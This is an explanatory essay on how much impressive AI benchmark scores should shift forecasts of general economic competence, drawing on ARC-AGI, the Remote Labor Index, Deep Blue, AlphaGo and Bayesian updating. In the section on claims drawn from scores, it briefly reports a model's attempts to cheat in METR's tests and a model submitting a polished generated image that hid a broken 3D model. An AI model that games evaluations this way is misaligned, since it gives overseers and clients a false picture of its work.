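# Narrow benchmark results and general economic competence: how much an impressive AI result should change a forecast

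## What is being inferred when an AI system does well on a test

Developers measure AI systems with tests, and forecasters read the scores as evidence of how soon machines could do paid work. Scores for the same system can suggest very different answers. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) shows that Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, solved 98.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning on small coloured grids. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reports that human judges rated the model's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs.

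Nobody disputes the numbers. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, also lists Fable 5 at 98.5%, tied for first with nine other entries, so the puzzles can no longer be used to rank the best models. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, from the company that helped to develop the freelance test, has the same 15.8%. It doesn't follow from the puzzle score that Fable 5 could do nearly any desk job, or from the freelance score that it is close to useless at work.

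The puzzle remains with models newer than Fable 5. In November 2026, its successor Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were first and second in the ranking that accompanied Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do in their own jobs. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

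A benchmark percentage depends on how hard the designers made the tasks and what they count as success, so Fable 5's 98.5% on puzzles and 15.8% on freelance work can't be compared on one scale. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that designers often calibrate benchmarks against what earlier AI systems could do, rather than against human performance. A high score on such a test shows that AI has improved since the test was designed, but not that it is as good as a worker.

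### How a score comes about

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Its developer feeds text, images and other data into a very large network of adjustable numbers and tunes the numbers until the outputs are useful. The finished model takes an input, such as a question or a picture, and returns an output, usually text. It needs a harness, which some writers call a scaffold, to open a file or click a button. The harness is ordinary software that passes instructions to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, stores notes and feeds the results back. A model that works through a job in many such rounds, using a harness, is called an agent.

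A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. In ARC-AGI-1, for example, each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, then a "before" grid with no partner. The solver has to work out the rule that turns "before" into "after" and produce the missing grid. A program checks each answer against the correct grid, and the score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

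Testing an AI system on freelance projects takes a far more elaborate setup. The Center for AI Safety ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code, a harness that software developers use every day, and added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. The agent had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics chip if the project needed one, and a spending limit of $150. A critic agent then opened the work as a demanding client might, checked it against the brief and sent it back for revision until it found no more problems or the budget ran out. Human evaluators then compared the result with the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) counts the work as a success if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version and a reasonable client would accept it.

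Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. It matters because a capable model can look weak in a poor setup. It also complicates comparisons over time. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, and Scale Labs' standard budget was $30 per task. By July 2026, the top score had risen to 15.8%, the models and harnesses had improved, and the budgets had grown. The two scores alone cannot show how much of the rise came from the models.

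Smaller choices affect scores too. Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, at its maximum effort setting and 88.3% one step down, while the setting made no difference on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's table uses each model's best score at any effort. Sometimes the scores being compared also cover different sets of tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional assignments, but Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113.

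The scorer can matter more than any of this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and tuned it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. The automated judge then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, where human judges had given 6.25%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it would have been adequate for comparing them, but anyone using it to measure how much freelance work GPT-5.5 could do would have overestimated by a factor of nearly three.

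### Four claims that people draw from a good score

People use a good score to support at least four claims, each of which says more than the one above it:

- The system can do this task.
- It can do other tasks.
- It can do a whole job.
- It will change the economy.

A high score doesn't establish even that a system can do the tested task unless its success is genuine. One Remote Labor Index project called for a floor plan, a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and photorealistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A judge who looked only at the picture would have credited GPT-5.5 with a skill it had not shown. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a related problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, because the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated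 the model's attempts to cheat.

A model may also do well on a test because its training data included the test's material. OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On a new version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. Still, anyone who had taken 78.5% as Sol's general success rate with software flaws would have greatly overestimated its performance on the new ones.

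The system also has to succeed dependably. A model that gets a question right on half its attempts can do the task in one sense, but not in the sense an employer has in mind. Some tests now measure dependability. On a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on each of five separate attempts.

Success on one task is evidence about other tasks only if there is reason to think that whatever produced it will also work elsewhere. Such reasons are often good for people, but for AI systems they need checking, even between tests that look closely related. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which comes from the same organisation. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the older tests measured a passive kind of reasoning, whereas the newer one puts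 an agent in an unfamiliar interactive environment to which it must adapt as it goes. Fable 5's results also vary widely across tasks. OpenAI's table gives it 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 44.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 17.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. These percentages do not share a scale either, but nobody could have worked out the low scores from the high ones.

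Doing a job includes finding out what the client or boss wants, gathering the background, deciding what to do first, and noticing and fixing problems. A benchmark usually does most of this for the system in advance, by supplying a clear brief and the necessary files. This is true even of the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with other people, physical labour, or a long wait before anyone could judge the result, all of which are common in ordinary jobs. Epoch's test goes a little further, because its tasks require a model to gather context and cope with the mess that Epoch's own staff face. Hong and colleagues found that the leading models on those tasks in October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. That doesn't mean they can do 65% of an employee's work, because a research plan with a third of its requirements missing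 may save a colleague some time or may have to be started again.

The claim about the economy adds conditions that have little to do with ability. The work has to be cheap enough, counting the wages of whoever checks it. Firms have to adopt the system and rearrange their work around it. The law has to allow this, and customers have to accept it. Even a system that passes a test can be too expensive to use. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every freelance project, each acceptable piece of work would have cost about $950 in computing, given its success rate of 15.8%. The professionals' prices had a median of $200 and a mean of about $633. The $950 figure overstates the cost, because the Center for AI Safety set the $150 limit so that most projects would finish below it, and a sensible client would give the AI only the kinds of project that suit it.

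AI can affect the economy without doing whole jobs. Help with single tasks may be enough to change what work firms want from people, and it doesn't always reduce demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both organisations have a commercial interest in that finding, and work could still have been lost elsewhere. Still, the study shows why we can't infer an economic effect directly from a success rate.

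### General economic competence

When an AI system achieves an impressive result, many observers want to conclude something somewhere between "it can do other tasks" and "it can do a whole job". General economic competence is the ability to do most of the varied tasks people are paid for, at an acceptable standard and cost. Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use similar terms. A narrow result is success on one task or one kind of task, such as the board game Go, olympiad mathematics or grid puzzles.

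The words "most" and "varied" in the definition rule out a system that is excellent at programming but poor at everything else, however much money it makes. "Acceptable" means good enough for the person paying, so a dull but usable floor plan counts. The definition doesn't require the system to hold a job by itself for a year. A system that could do a tenth of paid tasks cheaply and well would fall far short of general economic competence, but it could still put many people out of work.

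### Updating too much and updating too little

A forecaster assigns a probability to a claim, such as that AI will have general economic competence by 2030, and revises it as evidence comes in. Each revision is called an update. Its size should depend on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, so an impressive result that was expected either way should hardly change the forecast.

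Others act on such forecasts, knowingly or not. An employer has to decide whether to hire and train people for work that an agent may do in two years, or to buy the agent now. A government has to plan for tax revenue, schooling and unemployment. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the purpose of the Remote Labor Index as informing policy and businesses as well as AI research. Employers are already making such decisions. In the first half of 2026, American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. A company's stated reason is weak evidence of what AI can do, since the company may have had other reasons, or may have cut jobs in expectation of abilities that the systems do not yet have.

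One mistake is to update too much. A forecaster sees that an AI system scored 98.5% on a reasoning test, recalls that people who are good at such puzzles tend to be good at other things, and raises the probability of general economic competence by 2030 from 10% to 60%. The puzzle score doesn't justify so large an increase, even if AI does reach general economic competence by then. An employer who reasons the same way dismisses the design team, then finds that clients reject most of what the AI agent produces.

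The opposite mistake is to update too little. In October 2025 the low scores on the Remote Labor Index showed that the agents of the day could not do most freelance projects. They did not show that this would stay true for long, and Mazeika and colleagues reported even then that newer models were steadily improving on older ones. A forecaster who took 2.5% to mean that AI cannot do real work and stopped looking would have missed a sixfold rise in about eight months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July and GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September. OpenAI's own run of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9%, used a harness with two changed settings, so the result may not be due to the model alone. Even so, anyone who called the test out of reach in early July was proved wrong within two months.

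The same person can make both mistakes with the same pair of numbers. They can be too impressed by the 98.5%, which ten entries on ARC Prize's list now share, and not impressed enough by the 15.8%, which looks small until it is compared with the previous year's figure.

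## Why tasks that impress people can mislead about machines

A forecaster who sees a 98.5% puzzle score and expects wide competence to follow is assuming that abilities go together in machines as they do in people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical dimension, the general factor or g, accounts for much of the shared variation in scores. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why a hard feat is evidence of broader ability in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that also help with learning other things. A machine that plays equally well may have no such abilities.

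Exams rely on a similar regularity. An examiner asks a few questions and concludes from the answers that the candidate understands the subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) worked out formally when this is justified. They treat an interpretation of a concept, such as the haiku, as a rule that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. People hold a fairly small set of interpretations, because they misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore pick a short list of questions, called a keystone, that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly.

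Large language models, the text-trained models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have their own set of possible interpretations of a concept, F_l. If F_l includes misunderstandings that no person has, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, and they show that human exams are valid for models if F_l equals F_h, the set of human interpretations. That condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam would also work if every misunderstanding a model might have, including those no human has, would cause at least one wrong answer.

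To find out whether the problem arises in practice, the study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, where random guessing would have misclassified half. These models are now old, and their failure rates are a poor guide to current ones. But the results show that a correct definition, which would satisfy most teachers, was weak evidence of what those models could do with the concept.

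### Chess and Deep Blue

Chess is the classic case of a feat that misled people about machines. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and pioneer of computer science, wrote that the game was known to involve reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a machine would need all of these to play well. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson, an economist, says that people in the 1960s thought that if they could solve chess, they could certainly do anything.

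IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, worked mainly by search. A program of this kind looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays as well as possible. Much of the rest of Deep Blue's ability came from IBM's team, which, as Brundage (2016) notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, put a great deal of chess expertise into the system rather than having it learn the game from scratch.

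Newell's list was accurate for people. The mistake was to infer that any machine that plays chess must have general abilities. Those abilities are enough to learn chess, but a task may also have a shortcut that doesn't require them, and chess did. Chollet writes that neither Deep Blue nor the knowledge its builders gained could generalise to anything other than similar board games. Deep Blue couldn't even attempt a tax return, since it had no way to take one as input.

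### Buying skill

Chollet, who created the grid puzzles that became ARC-AGI-1, distinguishes skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a system performs a task. He defines intelligence as how efficiently the system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks depart from that experience. A developer can raise a system's skill to almost any level without improving this efficiency.

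Developers can make a program good at one task by building in knowledge, as IBM did, or by adding data. Chollet imagines a program that is little more than a look-up table. It stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game without learning anything that helped it play another. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

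Skill gained from task-specific training data still matters to someone forecasting paid work. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when the task itself is the goal, and a client who needs a floor plan has no reason to care how the system learned to draw one. But that skill is not evidence that the system can do the next task. A developer could even reach general economic competence by training for one skill after another, if the data for each were cheap enough. In 2019 Chollet thought the data were too expensive, citing a finding that 30 million training situations had been too few for a model to learn to drive by plain imitation.

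One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence, doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence. In practice, it has also proved hard to build a test on which developers can't raise scores through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose, and Fable 5 now solves nearly all of the original set while failing most freelance projects. The puzzle score can't show whether developers found a way to raise scores on grid puzzles too, or whether the model really does pick up new rules efficiently on small grids but this doesn't help much with a client's brief.

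Chollet also thought in 2019 that the evidence suggested the neural networks of the day were conceptually similar to his look-up table, though he left open that later methods might generalise better. GPT-6's result on ARC-AGI-3 makes that comparison much harder to defend. Even if the harness contributed to the result, a program that only copied stored actions would not get far in an unfamiliar environment.

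### Moravec's paradox and the first-step fallacy

If machines reach their results differently from people, then what people find hard is a poor guide to what machines will find hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the observation now called Moravec's paradox, that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at draughts, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement.

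Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Seeing, balancing and grasping draw on parts of the brain that encode, in his words, "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". Deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer that works only because those older parts support it. People are so good at the older skills that they don't notice any effort, so they think these skills are simple and that algebra, which takes noticeable effort, is deep.

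*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the same misjudgement among experts. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, said that if a typical person could do a mental task in under a second, AI could probably automate it now or soon. This makes little allowance for how much unconscious work people do in a second. When researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains", Mitchell asked for whom it was challenging. She borrowed the psychologist Gary Marcus's counterexample of charades, which children play happily and which requires acting, language and an understanding of what other people are thinking.

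Mitchell also revived an older criticism, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the mathematician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that all work on AI lies along one continuous path to real intelligence, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards a moon landing. For example, commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson, its question-answering system, a first step into a new era of computing, and others called OpenAI's GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence.

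The tree-climbing comparison works when a method has a limit that improving it can't overcome. This was true of Deep Blue, since no amount of faster chess search would have produced a program that could write a letter. But such a limit isn't always apparent in advance, and one of Mitchell's own examples, the large language model GPT-3, turned out differently. Its much larger descendants now write software and solve very difficult mathematics problems, so the people who called it a step towards something more general have been at least partly right. Mitchell reported in 2021 that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data would be enough or whether something fundamental was missing. A critic who names the fallacy therefore also has to explain what the system lacks and why more of the same won't supply it.

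### How people generalise about AI

Several research teams have tested whether people judge machines as they judge each other. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, recruited participants online and asked them how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. Each participant then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The team collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles. They call the pattern of revisions the human generalization function.

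For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their expectations. They saw no reason why a correct answer about a television comedy should bear on arithmetic. When they did revise, they followed patterns regular enough for a small language model to predict. The predicted chance of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Some revisions were mistaken. For example, people who saw a model solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do a simple sum, but Llama-2, a model from Meta, then got the sum wrong.

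Vafa and colleagues then asked how much such mistakes would harm someone who uses a model only where they trust it. The score for one question is yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where b is the person's confidence that the answer will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is how much doubting wrong answers matters relative to trusting right ones. A person with a given α should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

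At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models tested, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, 0.379, while a small model called Alpaca had the best, 0.392. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly than the others, but its successes also led people to trust it on questions that it got wrong. The reversal is only suggestive, because the gap at the 99% threshold is tiny, the estimate comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the calculation represents people with a statistical model of the participants.

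Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, looked at difficulty directly. They assume that people think of an agent as having a single level of ability and of tasks as lying on a single scale of difficulty. On those assumptions a success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability, and a failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. This is roughly how exam boards score people. The error comes in when people apply the human scale to a machine:

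perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far people project human difficulty onto the machine.

The tasks were 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. Dreyfuss and Raux measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, and gave the same problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. ChatGPT got 82% right and people averaged 67%. ChatGPT missed around a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including ones that hardly any adult missed.

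ChatGPT's success rate did not depend on how hard the problems were for people, but participants expected it to. One group of 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and another group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. For each extra 10 points of human difficulty, predicted success fell by about 6.6 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. On average, people expected ChatGPT to solve around 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

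The researchers then showed each participant one of the agent's successes or failures and asked for a new prediction on another problem. Among the 809 people judging ChatGPT, a success raised confidence more if the problem was hard for humans, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy. The researchers estimated that a success on a hard problem raised confidence about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, when the difficulty should have made no difference. A forecaster who is more impressed by an olympiad medal than by a correctly filled-in form is doing the same thing, though human difficulty may be slightly more informative in that case.

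Practice only partly corrected the habit. In a further experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and they saw the result of every choice. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both of two sets of problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on one set and 23% on the other. The best policy was to use the AI only for the set on which humans did worse. At the end, 34% of those who had worked with a chatty AI with a name still gave it every problem, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the same AI presented as a "black box".

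The same habit can also make people underestimate machines. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. The others saw equally useless answers that no person would give, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. Confidence in Dewey fell 80% more in the second group, and 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the first. Dewey was highly accurate overall. Its strange mistakes would have been alarming in a human adviser, but they were no stronger evidence against Dewey than the ordinary ones.

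Other results are mixed. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, and still did after seeing contrary evidence. But in an experiment with 577 people and an AI that drew diagrams, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that errors on easy diagrams did not reduce people's reliance on the AI significantly more than errors on hard ones. The effect may depend on the task, or it may be fading as people get used to how unevenly these systems perform. The experiments also mostly tested members of the public, and specialists might do better.

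### The AlphaGo Zero exchange

Specialists have not agreed either. In a 2017 dispute, two people who understood the same result drew opposite conclusions from it.

A year earlier, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion at Go, Brundage had argued that observers should allow for hardware, data and effort before treating the win as a leap in AI. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more hardware than any earlier Go program had used, and a team of 15 to 20 people had built it. On a single machine with one graphics chip, it was only slightly better than existing programs. It had also learned from a large collection of human games. Brundage said he would be more impressed by the generality of the methods if a system ever did as well by learning only from games against itself.

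AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and no hand-built knowledge of Go strategy, and became better than the best human players after three days of playing against itself. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips and used one neural network instead of AlphaGo's two.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued with Hanson for years about "foom", Yudkowsky's term for the idea that one AI system could improve so fast that it outstripped the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because ability in any field depends on large stores of accumulated knowledge and on special-purpose parts that many different firms develop. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view. Human experts had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind discarded all of it and still produced a stronger player. One laboratory had pulled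 well ahead of everyone else without relying on a market of suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that games against humans were no longer interesting.

Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero "clearly isn't" a general AI. He also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate its own experience, whereas the real world may be full of facts that no amount of fast thinking can replace. If that was now the main reason to expect slow progress, he wanted his opponents to write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it. His strongest point was that abilities had grown this fast in a system that lacked whatever makes people general and did not redesign itself. He admitted that this speed had surprised him too, and that he would have lost money betting against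 it.

Hanson answered that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy, not about single domains. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular things. Sorting algorithms order lists far faster than any clerk, and linear regression finds patterns that no one could find by eye. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and all of them together had not come close to general intelligence. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complication is the hard part. He argued that the best evidence about whether broad ability needs complexity would come from systems with broad ability, and the human brain was the only one available.

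Readers who commented on Hanson's reply thought he was treating weak evidence as no evidence. One wrote that he had listed reasons the result might not count without considering reasons it might. Hanson said he was giving the result the weight of one more simple general tool added to those that already existed. The reader pointed out that this missed what was unusual about the case. AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated system with a simpler one that worked better, rather than adding a tool to it. Someone who thinks complexity is the key to ability should not expect that.

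Hanson gave his best answer later in the discussion. He wrote that a large terrorist attack is evidence that attacks are becoming worse, but each day without one is evidence that they aren't, and over a long period the two may cancel out. Big advances in AI could work the same way. This is a fair point about anyone who updates on breakthroughs and ignores the quiet months between them, but it depends on someone actually counting both. In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo stood out from smooth progress but was no bigger than other jumps in the past 70 years of computing. He still put human-level AI at least a century away.

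Large language models have since provided evidence that neither man had, and much of it favours Yudkowsky. One general kind of network, trained with one broad approach, handles law, programming, translation and mathematics, and developers did not have to build a separate expert system for each. Progress has also been fast, on freelance projects as well as games and puzzles, and a century now looks like a very poor estimate.

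Hanson was also right about some important things. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which discarded human knowledge, language models absorbed an enormous amount of it from text, which is close to what he had said ability depends on. No laboratory has pulled far ahead of the others in the way Yudkowsky thought possible, and Anthropic and OpenAI are still trading first place. The best result on freelance projects came from a combination of parts, not from a model alone. Hanson also chose the right standard for general economic competence, which is the breadth of the world economy, but he gave too little weight to evidence that fell short of it.

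### One system, many unlike tasks

Moravec's paradox no longer fully holds. Mitchell's list of things that people do without thinking but that were hardest for machines included carrying on a conversation. Chatbots now do this routinely, and Dewey was doing it well enough to advise parents within a few years of her paper. The paradox remains more accurate for walking, handling objects and other physical skills, which is where Moravec originally applied it. Anyone who applies it to everything that feels easy will underestimate what AI can do in an office.

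Dreyfuss and Raux found that how hard a task is for people was uninformative about how well AI would do it. They did not find the reversal that people often read into the paradox, in which machines find tasks easier the harder they are for people. A reversal would at least let a forecaster use human difficulty to predict which tasks AI would do next.

The biggest change since Deep Blue is that a single system can now attempt a very wide range of tasks. Brundage wrote in 2016 that AlphaGo and related systems came from general methods for building narrow systems, and that progress on those methods did not imply much progress on general methods for building general systems. A chess program and a Go program might share a method, but neither could play the other's game. A language model can attempt mathematics, law and logic puzzles in the same question-and-answer format without anyone retraining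 it in between, as the models in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues did.

An impressive result from a language model is better evidence of wide ability than Deep Blue's victory was, because the same network that solves olympiad problems also drafts contracts and corrects spreadsheets. A change that made the model better at olympiad problems may have improved its other work too. It may also have had no effect on that work, if the developer trained the model heavily on olympiad problems or built a special harness for them. The developer's account of the training and the same version's results on tasks that nobody prepared it for both help to show which happened.

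A model that can attempt any task may still be much better at some than others. A person as strong at mathematics and as weak at office tasks as Fable 5 would be very strange. Someone who saw only the model's mathematics would overestimate its other abilities, and someone who saw only its office work would underestimate them.

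## How much a single score should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the size of an update. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the claim, R for the result that the forecaster has just seen, and P(R | H) for the probability of the result if the claim is true:

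P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the last fraction, the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim H that an AI system will do most remote jobs within two years. A new model then gets an excellent score on a hard reasoning test. The forecaster thinks such a score had a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if H is false. The forecaster sets the second probability that high because developers work hard on such tests whether or not remote jobs are within reach. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9 and the forecast rises to about 14%. If the forecaster had set the second probability at 0.1, the ratio would have been 9 and the new forecast 50%.

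The model did equally well in both versions. People impressed by a result tend to ask whether a system about to take over remote work would get this score, and it nearly always would. The forecast depends far more on how often systems that are not about to take over remote work get such a score.

History gives a little evidence about that number. Deep Blue won its match in 1997 and AlphaGo in 2016, and two years after each victory no system was close to doing most office jobs. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are some evidence against the view that such victories are rare when H is false.

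The forecaster described earlier, who went from 10% to 60% after seeing a puzzle score of 98.5%, multiplied the odds of H by 13.5. If P(R | H) was 0.9, that update makes sense only if a model had about a 1 in 15 chance of getting the score when H was false.

### Why an expected result can't move a forecast far

Likelihoods are hard to estimate, but people usually have some idea of how surprised they were, and that is enough to put a ceiling on the update. In terms of probabilities instead of odds, Bayes' rule is

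P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / P(R)

Since P(R | H) can't be more than 1, it follows that

P(H | R) ≤ P(H) / P(R)

Here P(R) is the probability the forecaster gave the result beforehand, averaged over H being true and H being false. A forecaster who gave the result an even chance can at most double the probability of any claim after seeing it. To raise a claim from 10% to 60%, the forecaster must have given the result at most a one-in-six chance, which is hard to defend for a puzzle score that ten entries now share.

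The table shows how this works for a forecaster who starts with a 10% probability that the claim is true and gives the score a 90% probability if it is.

| Probability of a good score if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Overall probability of a good score | Forecast after a good score | Forecast after a bad score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 20% | 1.8% |
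| 0.1 | 9 | 0.18 | 50% | 1.2% |

In the top row, a good score raises the forecast by only 4 percentage points, but a bad one would have lowered it by more than 7. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, is always the original 10%. A forecaster who can imagine results that would raise the forecast but none that would lower it has made a mistake.

A surprising result can justify a large update, but surprise alone is not enough. If a chess program won every game in exactly 40 moves, everyone would be astonished, but the result shouldn't change a forecast about remote jobs, because it is equally unlikely whether H is true or false.

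The same ceiling applies to pessimists. Suppose a sceptic was 50% sure in October 2025 that AI would still fail most freelance projects in five years, and 80% sure that the first scores on the Remote Labor Index would be very low. The top score of 2.5% could raise the 50% to 62.5% at most.

### The AlphaGo match

On 8 March 2016, the day before AlphaGo began its match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, forecasters on the public sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave it a 65% and 64% chance of winning, respectively. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February. For anyone who gave AlphaGo a 65% chance, its victory could multiply the probability of another claim by at most about 1.54 (1 divided by 0.65). A 10% forecast that AI would soon do most remote jobs could therefore rise to at most 15.4%, and would rise that far only if AlphaGo was certain to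 win assuming the claim was true.

The final forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), which drew 571 forecasters, was much higher, at 98%. But the question stayed open until 12 March, when AlphaGo was already two games up, so the 98% doesn't show what people expected before the match.

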